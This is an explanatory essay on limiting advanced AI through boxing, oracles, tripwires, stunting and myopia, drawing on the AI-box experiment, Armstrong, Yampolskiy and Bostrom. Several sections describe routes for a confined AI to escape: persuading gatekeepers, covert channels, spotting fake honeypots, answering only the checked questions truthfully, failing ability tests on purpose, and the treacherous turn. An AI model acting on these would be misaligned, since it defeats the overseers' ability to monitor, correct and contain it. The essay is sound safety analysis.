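# Were tripwires, oracles, stunting and myopia dismissed along with AI boxing?

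## Five ways to limit an AI system

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. One branch deals with systems that are more capable than the people who run them and might pursue goals their makers never intended. Writers proposed ways to limit such a system long before anyone could build one. Boxing would seal it off from the world, and making it an oracle would restrict it to answering questions. Tripwires would monitor it and shut it down at the first sign of trouble. Stunting would make it weaker, and myopia would keep it from planning far ahead.

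In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed boxing, stunting and tripwires as "capability control". A common objection to boxing is that a system clever enough to need a box could talk someone into opening it. Whether this and similar objections also count against the other four methods depends on what each method does.

### One task, five limits

Suppose a chemical company asks an AI system to design a new catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, so that an ammonia plant can run at a lower temperature. With no restrictions, the system reads the literature online, rents computers to simulate candidate materials, orders reagents, runs a robotic laboratory and revises its designs over several months. The company rewards it for the yield that the instruments report. The catalyst might work well but slowly release a poison. The system might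 tamper with the instruments because that is easier than improving the catalyst, or it might take over far more computing power than anyone intended.

Boxing confines a system so that it can affect the outside world only through a few approved channels. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes the aim as minimizing the system's interaction with the outside. The company would load the literature onto a computer with no network connection or robot arms, and leave one screen of text for its chemists to read. The system could not rent computers, order reagents or touch the instruments, but its skill and goals would be unchanged. The chemists would be its gatekeepers, the people who communicate with a boxed system and could let it out. The text might persuade one of them to plug in a cable, or they might follow a dangerous recipe without noticing the danger.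 Some channels are also easy to overlook. Circuits give off radio waves as they run, for example, so a careful builder would put the computer inside a metal mesh. Complete isolation would remove these risks, but the company would then get no catalyst from the system.

An oracle is an AI system built only to answer questions, which limits the kind of output it can produce. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) describes one as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) refers to "confined AIs that can only answer questions", which makes boxing part of the definition. But an oracle doesn't have to be boxed, since it could take questions from millions of people over the open internet. A boxed system could also do more than answer questions, such as run a robotic laboratory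 inside a sealed building.

The company that uses an oracle asks which material would work at the lower temperature, gets an answer, and does everything else itself. It no longer has to worry about what the system might buy or build, but the answer itself can still be dangerous. Armstrong lists traps, social engineering and dependence on the oracle among the remaining dangers. The danger varies with the question. Chemists can check a claimed yield by running the reaction, but a claim that the material will shed nothing harmful over twenty years is much harder to check, and a deceptive system could lie about that even if it reported the yield honestly.

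A tripwire is a test or monitor, possibly hidden from the system, that shuts the system down when it detects dangerous activity. The company can use one and still leave the laboratory and the network connection in place. *Superintelligence 13*, Katja Grace's guide to part of Bostrom's book for an online reading group, lists behavior, ability and content as things a tripwire could test. For the catalyst system, a behavioral tripwire might cut the power if the system reached for the instrument settings. An ability tripwire might test the system each week on designing poisons and pause it if the score passed a set mark. A content tripwire would scan the system's internal processes for signs that it intended to deceive. The company could also plant a honeypot, a tempting but forbidden opportunity, such as a fake network port wired to the off switch.

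A tripwire does not change the system until it fires. It misses harm that nobody thought to test for, and it fires too late to stop harm done in a single step. A system that recognized the port as a fake would leave it alone. Even a tripwire that works as designed makes nobody safer if staff who are behind schedule restart the system after a token fix.

Stunting limits a system's intellectual faculties or its access to information. The company might run the system on slow hardware with little memory, or remove everything about toxic compounds from its library. Restricting what flows into a box is also stunting, since it protects people by keeping the system ignorant. The system's channels and goals stay the same, but it can work out less. How much less is hard to judge, because data about one subject carry information about others. A library of catalyst experiments also records which instruments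 exist, how laboratories work and what chemists already know, and a strong reasoner could infer a good deal from that. Grace's guide notes that it is difficult in practice to limit a system enough to avoid danger while keeping it useful. In this example, ignorance is also a hazard, because a system that knows no toxicology cannot warn anyone that its catalyst sheds a poison.

Myopia is the property of optimizing only for near-term results. In the extreme case, according to an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, a perfectly myopic agent works on the current task without attempting to influence what comes later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give the idea a mathematical form for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest expected total

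r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ the reward for the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. Myopic training sets γ to zero, so only r₁ matters.

Suppose the catalyst system works in two steps: it first writes the procedure for measuring yield and then designs the material. A sound procedure earns 5 points now and leads to 5 points later. A lax one, which almost any material would pass, earns 4 now and leads to 10 later. With γ at 1, training favors the lax procedure by 14 points to 10, as it does by smaller margins for any lower γ above 0.2. With γ at zero, the sound procedure wins by 5 to 4, without anyone having to notice that the lax one is a cheat. But if the lax procedure earned 6 points immediately, myopic training would also favor it. Farquhar and colleagues call this single-step reward hacking, meaning a single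 undesired action that scores well, and say that their method does not prevent it.

Pure myopia would also ruin the search for a catalyst, because groundwork such as calibrating an instrument earns no immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a second reward, an overseer's estimate of how much the present step will help later, made without waiting for the outcome. The system can then learn long plans, provided the overseer recognizes the value of each step. They prove that, in their model, a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to control the present approval, so it might still learn to flatter the overseer. It will also probably never learn a brilliant plan whose merit no overseer could have recognized.

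All of this describes short-horizon training, which is meant to produce myopia but may not. *Open Problems in Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and points out that the first does not guarantee the second. A catalyst system that had acquired a long-range aim in some other way could keep it.

### Capability control and motivation selection

Capability control limits what a system can do, so when it works, it works regardless of the system's goals. Motivation selection shapes what a system wants to do. It leaves the system's abilities in place and relies on the system not wanting to misuse them.

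The terms "capability control" and "motivation selection" are Bostrom's, and the EA Forum entries *Capability control method* and *motivation selection method* draw the same distinction between what a system can do and what it wants to do. One way to apply it is to imagine that the catalyst system's goals turn hostile and ask how much protection would remain. The computer would still be isolated and the hardware would still be slow. Using the fake port would still trigger the off switch, although a hostile system may have more reason to look for a way around it. So boxing, stunting and tripwires fairly clearly belong to capability control.

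The result for oracles is mixed. *Superintelligence 15*, Grace's guide to the next part of the book, explains that an oracle may be a tool or an agent that can act only by answering, and that its makers can constrain it through both capability control and motivation selection. The text-only interface would survive the bad night, but the system's disposition to answer truthfully would not, and the company needs that disposition to rely on answers it cannot check.

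The right goal is not obvious either. If the company had the system maximize its accuracy over all the questions it will ever receive, the system would gain by steering the chemists toward easy ones. A better goal might be to answer only the current question, using a stored library and a fixed number of computing steps, and then stop. The company would reset the machine before the next question. This is an example of domesticity, the motivation selection method that gives a system goals that limit the scope of its ambitions and activities. An oracle in the full sense therefore combines restricted output with a modest goal, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

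How to classify myopia depends on why the system does not look ahead. A system that cannot calculate next month's consequences lacks an ability, while one that calculates them correctly but gives them no weight has an unusual goal. Farquhar and colleagues mostly have the second case in mind. Their agent may "know" how to set up an undetectable exploit and still not do so, because it does not "care" about the returns from a later action. But the two cases can coincide. One of their experiments uses value iteration, a planning procedure that looks one step further ahead with each round of calculation. Stopping it after a given number of rounds is equivalent to giving the agent a horizon of that many steps, so the same intervention reduces both its calculation and its concern for the future. Myopic training also tends to leave a system without strategies it would otherwise have learned, which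 looks more like a limit on ability.

One scheme in Bostrom's book is close to this border. Grace's guide classes it as an incentive method, which arranges a system's surroundings so that cooperating serves the system's goals. The system values secret number sequences, or tokens, that its operators hand out one at a time. The first is worth 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second 99% of what remains, and so on. If cooperating gives it a better than 99% chance of the next token, and rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing all the tokens, then cooperation brings more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, of the maximum, and rebellion at most 98%. The difference is small, but a system that maximized its expected satisfaction would cooperate. The scheme depends on the system's surroundings, because the operators must control the tokens, but it also requires a system that values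 the near future far more than the distant future, which is very close to myopia.

### When an objection carries over

The question is whether critics of boxing extended their objections to oracles, tripwires, stunting and myopia, and whether those objections apply there. An objection to boxing applies to another method only if its premises are also true of that method.

The objection about persuasion assumes that a person reads what the system writes, that the system can persuade this person, and that this person has the power to let it out. The objection does not apply to a tripwire that cuts the catalyst system's power when it touches the instrument settings, because nobody reads or decides anything before the power is cut. Afterwards, an engineer reads the logs and chooses whether to restart the system. All three assumptions may hold at that point, since a system that expected someone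 to read its logs could have written them to persuade that reader. For stunting, the second assumption is the one to examine, and whether it holds depends on how much the company has weakened the system.

Other objections have little to do with confinement or gatekeepers. Grace remarks that boxing, stunting and tripwires may only stall a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, because someone less careful will eventually build an unrestricted one that overtakes it. That argument depends on the method making a system less useful and on a rival being willing to skip it, so it could apply to several methods even if none of them resembles a box.

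Even if an objection to boxing doesn't apply to another method, that method may still fail. For example, a fake port used as a tripwire is useless if the system recognizes it as fake, although the persuasion objection doesn't apply there.

Grouping methods, rejecting them and neglecting them are easily confused. An author who puts stunting and boxing in the same table has grouped them, perhaps only because both limit what a system can do. A pharmacology textbook likewise lists aspirin and morphine as painkillers without implying that both are addictive. To reject stunting, an author has to claim that it would fail or that its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. It also matters whether that claim covers every use of stunting or only its use as the main safeguard against a superintelligence. Researchers neglect a method when they do little work on it, so the evidence of neglect is in later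 papers, experiments and working systems. They may neglect a method that nobody ever argued against, perhaps because no existing system is capable enough to try it on.

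## 2000–2012: the arguments against boxes and oracles

Most of the arguments against boxing were circulating well before Bostrom's book. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, was replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could physically confine superhuman machines or bind them with built-in rules, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner, within some years of his own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

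At that ratio, a year in the house takes about 32 seconds outside, so the masters would have about five minutes to examine a decade's work. The prisoner is no cleverer than they are. Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman". He expected a strongly superhuman mind to differ far more from a human one, just as a dog's mind run at high speed would probably not reach human insight. His argument therefore depends only on the prisoner having more time, and it is weaker if the masters control the pace. If they accepted one page a week, the prisoner would have about 19,000 years to polish each page, but he could learn from only one reaction in that time.

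Vinge had a different objection to built-in rules, one that applies even if no system escapes. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a system clearly less able than unrestricted ones, and that human competition would favor the more dangerous models.

### The AI-box experiment

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argued that only an AI with the right goals would be safe, role-played an AI to try to settle a dispute about whether human gatekeepers could keep one contained. His opponents proposed sealed hardware with a single text channel to the programmers, who could always refuse to let the AI out. Yudkowsky replied that a mind both faster and better than a human one could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal".

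Two people meet in a private chat channel, one as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, and talk for at least two hours. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets it out. Otherwise the AI player pays the gatekeeper a sum agreed in advance. Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 in July. According to *AI in a box*, a forum post by Arepo (2011), both let him out, although one had thought this unlikely and the other had said he did not think it possible. In 2008 Yudkowsky reported that he had played three more games for much larger stakes, winning one and losing two, which brought the total to three releases in five games.

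The only agreed rules in the two 2002 games were secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol after the second game, and says he had voluntarily followed its rules for the AI player in both. Under the protocol, the AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not offer real money or favors. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic and dropping out of character, as long as he keeps talking.

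Some rules make the AI's task harder than it would be in reality. Persuading the gatekeeper to accept a complex blueprint, or to grant limited internet access, does not count as a release, though a real system might well escape that way. Other rules make the task easier. The gatekeeper must decide without consulting friends or a committee. He also cannot run his own tests, because the AI player supplies every result. If he demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and the cure counts as delivered.

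Neither player may reveal what they said unless both consent. Yudkowsky has refused to say how he won because, he says, skeptics who read a transcript would insist that *they* would not have fallen for it. But without transcripts, outsiders can't tell which argument worked, or whether it would work outside a game. For example, a gatekeeper in the game might give in because a surprising result would get people to take the danger seriously, a reason a real gatekeeper would not have. The protocol seems to rule out that appeal, but outsiders have to trust the players that nobody made it.

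The games count against the claim that a person who has firmly decided to say no cannot be talked out of it. Each release refutes that claim for the person concerned. But the games are very weak evidence of how often gatekeepers would fail. Even if the five games were a random sample of gatekeepers, a 95% confidence interval for the release rate would run from about 15% to 95%. The sample was far from random, because Yudkowsky played the AI every time and his stated policy was to play only against advocates of boxing who said they could not imagine being persuaded. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

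It is unclear whether role-playing makes a gatekeeper easier or harder to convince than a real one would be. One commenter in *AI box role plays*, a LessWrong discussion, expected a real gatekeeper to be harder to convince, since he would be trying not to destroy the world. Another pointed out that a player who wants to win can ignore every consequence inside the story, whereas a real gatekeeper might open the box because keeping it shut looked worse. Other people have since played, with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage claimed one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, then revised Yudkowsky's rules after finding them lacking. Another player reported losing in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*.

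All these games are between two humans, but the dispute is about a superhuman persuader. If a human can sometimes talk his way out, a much better persuader presumably could too, but a human's failure is almost no evidence about whether the better persuader would fail.

### What gets into the box

Yudkowsky wrote a short story in 2008 about what goes into the box, rather than what comes out of it, as in the gatekeeper problem. In the story, the stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a code that forms a grid of about four million bits. Another grid arrives every ten years. The people of Earth, who have an average IQ of 140, work out that they are watching a film from another universe, infer its physics and conclude that their own world is a simulation running on its makers' computers. They learn the makers' language while pretending to be slow, talk their way onto the makers' internet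 and trick someone there into mixing vials whose contents assemble into tiny machines. This takes half a billion years on Earth but three days for the makers, who never suspect anything.

The story puts the reader in the AI's place, and the mathematics behind it is sound. One bit of data can at best rule out half of the remaining hypotheses, so four million bits could in principle single out one possibility among two to the power of four million. People come nowhere near that limit, and a better reasoner might come much closer. But the limit applies only to data that bear on the question. A film of a falling apple may contain a lot of information about gravity and almost none about the person holding the camera, and Yudkowsky grants that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. One reader also objected that the humans in the story interpret the first grid with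 minds formed by a rich world of their own. They also think about sixty billion times faster than their hosts, compared with a million times in Vinge's house. The story makes it plausible that a boxed AI could learn more about the outside world than its builders expect, but it doesn't show how much a particular system could infer from a particular library.

The philosopher David Chalmers was more hopeful at first. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of one of his talks, he argued that the most plausible and safest route to superhuman AI is to let it evolve inside a simulated world that humans create and monitor. There should be "no red pills", which let people out of the simulation in the film *The Matrix*. In his 2010 article, he concluded that a truly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless, because a system that has no effect on us is of no use or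 interest to us. We must at least observe it, and observing it already lets information out.

The people watching the system will also have some means of giving it more access. It can try to persuade them by describing the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save. A superintelligence could be more persuasive by working out human psychology in detail and saying whatever would get it released. Even without a conversation, if it had read enough human texts, it could behave in ways that led its observers to let it out. Builders would therefore have to keep information about people from leaking in, including quirks in the simulated world that hint at a designer.

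Chalmers nonetheless recommended building AI in virtual worlds as a temporary precaution. He thought that confining a superintelligence was almost certainly hopeless, but that observing early AI systems in a virtual world for a period would almost certainly be safer than giving them bodies in our world.

### Confinement as a security problem

Since the 1970s, computer scientists had been working on a more modest version of the problem, which was how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it passed nothing on. The program could write the data to a file that others can read, hide a message in the amount of the bill, or use a covert channel, which is one that nobody intended for communication at all. No rigorous method is likely to find every covert channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

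In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied this way of thinking to Chalmers's problem. He reviewed existing methods of confining an AI and proposed a more secure protocol. He wanted builders to disguise the system's source code and hardware, and to supply its important modules only in homomorphically encrypted form, which allows a computer to work on data without decrypting them. The system could use those modules, and even improve itself, but it could not study them. A reader on LessWrong asked why he would not encrypt the whole system that way.

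He also worried that guards could be harmed by information they read. He imagined a system telling a religious guard about every contradiction in his scripture until the man doubted the purpose of his life. However, he judged the AI-box experiment unscientific and explicitly designed to show that confinement is impossible. His case for caution rested more on the number of ways a system could escape. In a later IAI essay, *The AI containment problem*, he gives the example of a system that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan.

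Yampolskiy claimed only that his protocol might delay the harm. The later essay calls long-term confinement unlikely, and its stated hope is to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. Chalmers reached a similar conclusion, and both he and Yampolskiy, two of the main sources for the view that boxes fail, recommended better boxes.

### The argument in numbered form

These writers emphasize different things, but their arguments fit together:

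1. The system is hostile, in the sense that it has goals which its keepers would oppose and which getting out would serve.
2. It is more capable than its keepers.
3. It must have a channel to the outside, because otherwise it is useless.
4. The keepers or the barrier have flaws that the system can find and exploit.

So, given time, it will get out, or it will get what it wants from inside.

None of these writers proves that the system would be hostile, but they hardly need to. People build a box because they are unsure of the system's goals, so it is fair to ask how the box would perform if those goals were bad. It is also hard to dispute that a useful system needs an output channel, but channels vary widely. A system allowed to print one digit a day would still have some use, and it would have far less room to persuade anyone than one that writes essays.

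These arguments are weakest where they infer that a more capable system will find a usable flaw. A grandmaster will still lose to a beginner if he starts with only a king. Likewise, a system may be far more capable than its keepers and still be unable to beat a particular barrier. Vinge supported the inference by pointing to the system's thinking time, Chalmers to its detailed understanding of human psychology, and Yampolskiy to the number of channels that designers fail to foresee. These points make a usable flaw likely when the system is vastly superior and the box is complicated, but they make a weaker case against a simple box around a system slightly cleverer than its keepers.

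The words "given time" also matter. Suppose that each conversation carries an independent chance p of a release. After n conversations the chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the risk is about 10% over ten conversations and about 97% over a year of daily conversations. A chemical company that asked its catalyst system ten questions and then wiped the machine would take a much smaller risk than one that consulted it daily. The critics would answer that p is close to 1 for a superintelligence, so limiting the number of conversations wouldn't help. They may be right, but nobody has measured p for such a system, and it can't be estimated from games between humans.

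### Does an oracle need goals?

The separate case against oracles starts with how they work internally. In *Dreams of friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) responded to people who kept proposing a superintelligence that would answer questions instead of acting. They tended to add that such a system would need no goals and so could not have bad ones. He replied that it would still have to be a powerful optimization process, one that searches a huge range of possibilities for the few that meet a standard. It would have to decide what to learn and how to think, and choose one answer out of all those it could give.

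The catalyst question shows why. Choosing five elements from a list of twenty allows 15,504 combinations, even before considering proportions or temperatures. To pick a good one, an oracle needs a standard for judging them, and its designers may choose the wrong standard. Yudkowsky imagined a naive oracle that filled the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions, because those take little time and few resources to answer. This failure comes from the goal the designers gave the system, and it can happen even if no gatekeeper makes a mistake.

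Yudkowsky's argument does not cover every oracle. A program can rank all 15,504 combinations by predicted performance without any tendency to interfere with the laboratory or the rest of the world. It has a standard for judging answers but no preferences about the world. The argument is stronger when the oracle has to choose which data to gather, or rewrite its own code to answer better, because a system that does those things well is already planning actions and weighing their effects. How widely the argument applies therefore depends on whether an oracle could be good enough to be worth having without doing those things.

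He also denied that designers could simply forbid an oracle to affect the world, because all computation has physical effects. One example in the comments on *Dreams of friendliness* is a spinning hard drive, which moves things outside the room by tiny distances. An oracle therefore could not obey an order to have no effects, and to obey an order to have no *important* effects, it would have to know what people consider important.

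Yudkowsky opposed using an oracle as a substitute for getting the goals right, but he did not reject oracles outright. One commenter asked whether it would be worth making the first AI with good goals an oracle as well, or whether that would be like adding two bits of safety to the fifty that the underlying theory already supplied. Yudkowsky answered that he reconsidered the idea every year or so, because Bostrom thought it might be important, and asked himself "how much safety it would buy".

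Chalmers passed over question-answering systems for another reason. He grouped them with limits on a system's cognitive capacities, separately from the simulated world. He thought a system without goals of its own might well pose fewer risks and be a useful first step. But he expected this approach to be unstable, because someone would eventually build autonomous systems with abilities like ours, so he didn't discuss it further.

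### Tool AI

The dispute over goals resumed in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. He complained, among other things, that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool: it works out a route and displays it, and the user does the driving. Karnofsky imagined a far more general system that worked the same way. An agent and a tool would both use the available data to calculate which action would maximize some quantity. The agent would then carry out that action, while the tool would show it to a person, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. He argued that such a tool would not be trapped, because it would have no motives.

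*What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a reader's comment on the exchange, asks what separates the two machines if people order a tool to maximize some quantity and program an agent to maximize the same one. On Karnofsky's account, the calculation could be identical, but a person looks at the tool's plan before anything happens. The value of that review depends on how well the person can judge the plan.

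Yudkowsky concentrated on this in his reply the following month. Karnofsky's system would need to understand what the user wants, model the world, find good plans without trying every one, and explain the result, and nobody had said how it would do any of these. Google Maps works because its standard for a good route is simple and a driver can look over the route. A plan for an ammonia plant might have ten thousand consequences, and the system can show the user perhaps twenty of them. It will mention that the catalyst slowly sheds a poison only if something in its design marks poison as worth mentioning. If the designers score its summaries by whether users approve the plan, they will be training it to write persuasive ones. Yudkowsky concluded that such a planning system would still need specialists in making an AI's goals safe.

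Karnofsky's distinction partly holds up against this reply. People who must approve a plan before it is carried out have a chance to catch mistakes, which they would not have if an agent acted at once. But Yudkowsky showed that this chance may be worth little when the plan is long and its consequences are unfamiliar, which is also when people would most want the system's help.

### Which of these arguments need a box

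In the AI-box experiment, a gatekeeper decides whether to let the AI out. An unboxed oracle doesn't need to be let out, so the experiment bears on it only indirectly, as evidence that text can change a determined person's mind. Vinge's version applies more easily, because his prisoner gets free by giving advice that looks helpful, and a hostile oracle could likewise achieve its aims through people who follow its advice, whether or not it was boxed. The worry about covert channels also comes from boxing. A cooling fan that can send Morse code matters only if the system would use it to send something that its permitted answers would not carry.

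Yudkowsky argues that a question-answerer needs a standard for its answers and that a planner must decide which consequences to report. Neither argument depends on confinement or assumes a hostile system, since an oracle that does exactly what its designers specified could fail in both ways. Chalmers doubts that builders will stop at question-answerers for long, and that doubt would hold even if every oracle were perfectly safe.

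The two sets of arguments were nevertheless easy to confuse, partly because of how people defined an oracle. *Leakproofing the Singularity* lists both "AI-Box" and "Oracle AI" as keywords, and Armstrong's definition in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* includes the box, although he counts oracles as "strictly safer than general AIs". On that definition, any objection to confinement is also an objection to part of the oracle. It has much less force against Karnofsky's tool, whose safety was never supposed to depend on confinement.

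## 2012–2014: how two taxonomies sorted the methods

Armstrong made the box part of his definition of an oracle. But in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, he cites the AI-box experiment and accepts the critics' main point, that a box alone would not make a superintelligence safe. He then considers what people could add to the box. He had already worked on that question with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in their 2012 paper, *Thinking inside the box*, and both papers sort the possible additions into the same three classes. In 2014, Bostrom used only two classes and classified several methods differently.

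### Three classes of precaution for an oracle

In the earlier scheme, capability control means securing the oracle physically or limiting the information that reaches or leaves it. Motivational control gives the oracle motives that would not lead it to harm people. The remaining class, checks and balances, contains methods that are meant to detect dangerous behavior early, so that someone can shut the oracle down. These methods do not limit the oracle's abilities or directly change its motives.

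The physical measures are deliberately crude because, Armstrong writes, an oracle might use a blinking light to hack an advanced electronic lock but couldn't kick down a wall without limbs. He suggests a metal cage, perhaps full of inert gas, with no moving parts that the oracle could control. Builders could surround the cage with explosives and bury everything in a concrete bunker.

Other capability controls limit what the oracle can learn or communicate, and Armstrong thinks a narrow output would be very useful. An oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per answer. A hundred answers carry about 158 bits, or roughly twenty characters of plain text, which leaves little room for a persuasive argument. If the oracle could give probabilities to three significant figures, each answer would carry about ten bits, so sixteen answers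 would convey about as much. The finer answers may still be preferable, because people would need fewer follow-up questions. Neither limit stops the oracle from choosing answers that push human research in a direction it prefers.

Armstrong then lists three weaker measures, in decreasing order of usefulness. Operators could reset the oracle after each run, which prevents some long-term plans from forming. They could run it on virtual machines inside other virtual machines, so that it faces several fake levels of reality. They could also restrict its input, which Armstrong puts last because the oracle learns something about the people who question it from every question, and they cannot calculate how much.

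He sees more room for progress in motivational control and describes three ways to attempt it. One is for programmers to write rules, such as a time limit on each answer or a list of resources the oracle may use. Whether these rules work depends on how well their terms are defined. For example, a rule might permit the oracle to kill someone painlessly for some greater good if that person would die within a microsecond anyway. An oracle that could redefine its clock might then count a thousand years as a microsecond.

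Trainers could instead reward good behavior and hope that the oracle learns the intent of a rule that nobody knows how to write down. But they could not be sure what it had learned, and because the rewards come from people, it would also learn to influence people. Finally, designers could write a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much the system values them. They could include a high discount rate to keep the oracle from planning too far ahead, or make it indifferent to a particular event, such as the detonation of the explosives around it.

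A high discount rate is a form of myopia, so in this scheme myopia belongs with the methods that shape motives. The reset also interferes with long-term plans, but it comes under capability control because it erases the oracle's preparations whether or not the oracle cares about the future.

### Checks and balances

Armstrong thinks operators can get some use out of checking a random selection of answers. Suppose that a fraction f of the oracle's answers is false, and that the operators check n of them. The chance that every checked answer turns out to be true is

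(1 − f)ⁿ

If 0.3% of the answers are false and the operators check 1,000, the chance that they find no false answer is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An oracle that lies at least 0.3% of the time would fail the test at least 95% of the time. A thousand checks are about as informative about a million answers as about fifty thousand, so the operators of a heavily used oracle need to check only a small fraction of its answers.

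An oracle could pass the test and still lie many times. If it gave a million answers and 0.3% were false, it would have lied 3,000 times. If it told only one lie in a million answers, a thousand checks would have only a 0.1% chance of finding it, and that lie might be enough to cause harm if it concerned something important, such as whether a catalyst releases poison.

The calculation also depends on the oracle being unable to tell which answers people will check. If it can, it will answer those truthfully, and the test will reveal nothing about the others. Armstrong therefore wants the operators to choose which answers to check after the oracle has answered, and to ask only questions that they could solve themselves, given enough time. The second condition rules out many of the questions for which people would want a superintelligence.

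He also suggests putting the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would then succeed only if all of them told the same one. Suppose the chemical company asks two oracles which of twenty elements to add to its catalyst, and both lie by picking one of the nineteen wrong elements at random. They agree about 5% of the time. But if the company asks a yes-or-no question, there is only one false answer, so two lying oracles always agree. Limiting an oracle to fewer possible answers makes it harder for the oracle to manipulate people, but it also makes comparing oracles less useful. Comparison is also less useful if the oracles have similar goals, because the same lie may then serve them all.

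Armstrong is less convinced by honeypots, which he considers important for detecting betrayal early in development but almost useless against a superintelligence. He compares them to the forbidden apple in the Garden of Eden, which tests Adam and Eve only while they are dumb. If they were smarter than God, they would avoid such an obvious trap.

Armstrong judges checks and balances "probably too uncertain to rely on". He considers capability control useful but thinks people probably already have a good idea of how to do it. He concludes that further study of either class would probably bring only minor gains, and that the main room for improvement lies in motivational control. He was therefore advising less research on both confinement and detection before Bostrom's book appeared. He finds every method beyond physical security, including the motivational ones, insufficient, problematic or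 even dangerous, and blames this partly on how little they have been studied.

### The treacherous turn

Before he lists any methods of control in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argues against relying on observation. He considers a plan to keep an AI in a sandbox, a controlled test environment, and release it only if it behaves well there. A friendly AI would behave well, but so would an unfriendly one clever enough to see that good behavior would get it released. The unfriendly AI would reveal its real aims only when people could no longer stop it, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

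A test can distinguish between two kinds of system only if they are likely to respond to it differently. Suppose the operators think their system is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. If a hostile system would reveal itself in half of all tests, ten clean results raise the probability that the system is friendly from 50% to about 99.9%. If a hostile system would never reveal itself, the probability stays at 50% however many results are clean.

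Bostrom applies the same reasoning to tests of ability. An AI that expects rapid progress to alarm its makers may fail the harder tests on purpose. Its programmers could secretly monitor its code and internal workings, but a sufficiently clever AI would realize they might be doing so and adjust its thinking accordingly.

He also describes how sensible people could come to ignore the danger. Over several decades, automated cars and military robots cause some accidents, and engineers find that smarter software would have prevented each accident. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Industries and careers grow up around the technology, and earlier warnings look foolish. Then a team tests a far more general AI in a sandbox, gets excellent results and releases it. Bostrom explains that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

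The term also covers cases in which the AI is not simply waiting for a chance to strike. An AI might not mind being shut down because it expects its programmers to replace it with a system that has similar goals. It could then malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it think they have learned something and trust the next design more.

In another of Bostrom's examples, the AI has no hidden plan at first. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and for a long time the best way to do that is to give helpful answers and earn money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that it could achieve its goal more fully by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain. Before then, a monitor looking for an intention to deceive would have found none.

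Bostrom concludes that a good record during development does not show that a superintelligence will be safe, and he presents his two classes of control methods as alternatives to relying on such a record. These methods include tripwires, some of which monitor behavior. Including them is consistent with his conclusion, because operators can treat a triggered tripwire as a sign of danger without assuming that a system that triggers none is safe.

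### From three classes to two

The table at the end of the book's ninth chapter lists boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires under capability control. Under motivation selection it lists domesticity, direct specification, indirect normativity and augmentation. Direct specification means writing the system's goals or rules explicitly. Indirect normativity means giving the system a procedure for working out what its goals should be. Augmentation means starting with a mind that already has acceptable motives, such as a human one, and making it more intelligent.

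The number of classes fell from three to two partly because the subject changed from oracles in the 2012 scheme to superintelligence of any kind in the book's ninth chapter. Some of the earlier methods work only on a system that gives answers, and Bostrom saved those for the next chapter, on oracles.

| Method | Class in 2012 | Place in the 2014 book |
|---|---|---|
| Cage and no manipulators | Capability control | Capability control: boxing |
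| Narrow output | Capability control | Capability control: boxing |
| Restricted input | Capability control | Capability control: stunting |
| Reset after each run | Capability control | Chapter 10: procedure for running an oracle |
| Virtual worlds | Capability control | No entry of their own |
| Rules about time and resources | Motivational control | Motivation selection: domesticity |
| High discount rate | Motivational control | Capability control: incentive methods |
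| Honeypots | Checks and balances | Capability control: tripwires |
| Random checks of answers | Checks and balances | Chapter 10: oracles |
| Comparison of several oracles | Checks and balances | Chapter 10: capability control for oracles |

Bostrom classifies physical security and narrow output as Armstrong did. He keeps restricted input in the same class but moves it to a different part of it. In his taxonomy, boxing covers information leaving a system, while stunting covers information entering it. Stunting also includes slow hardware and small memory, which are limits on the machine itself and have no counterpart in Armstrong's list.

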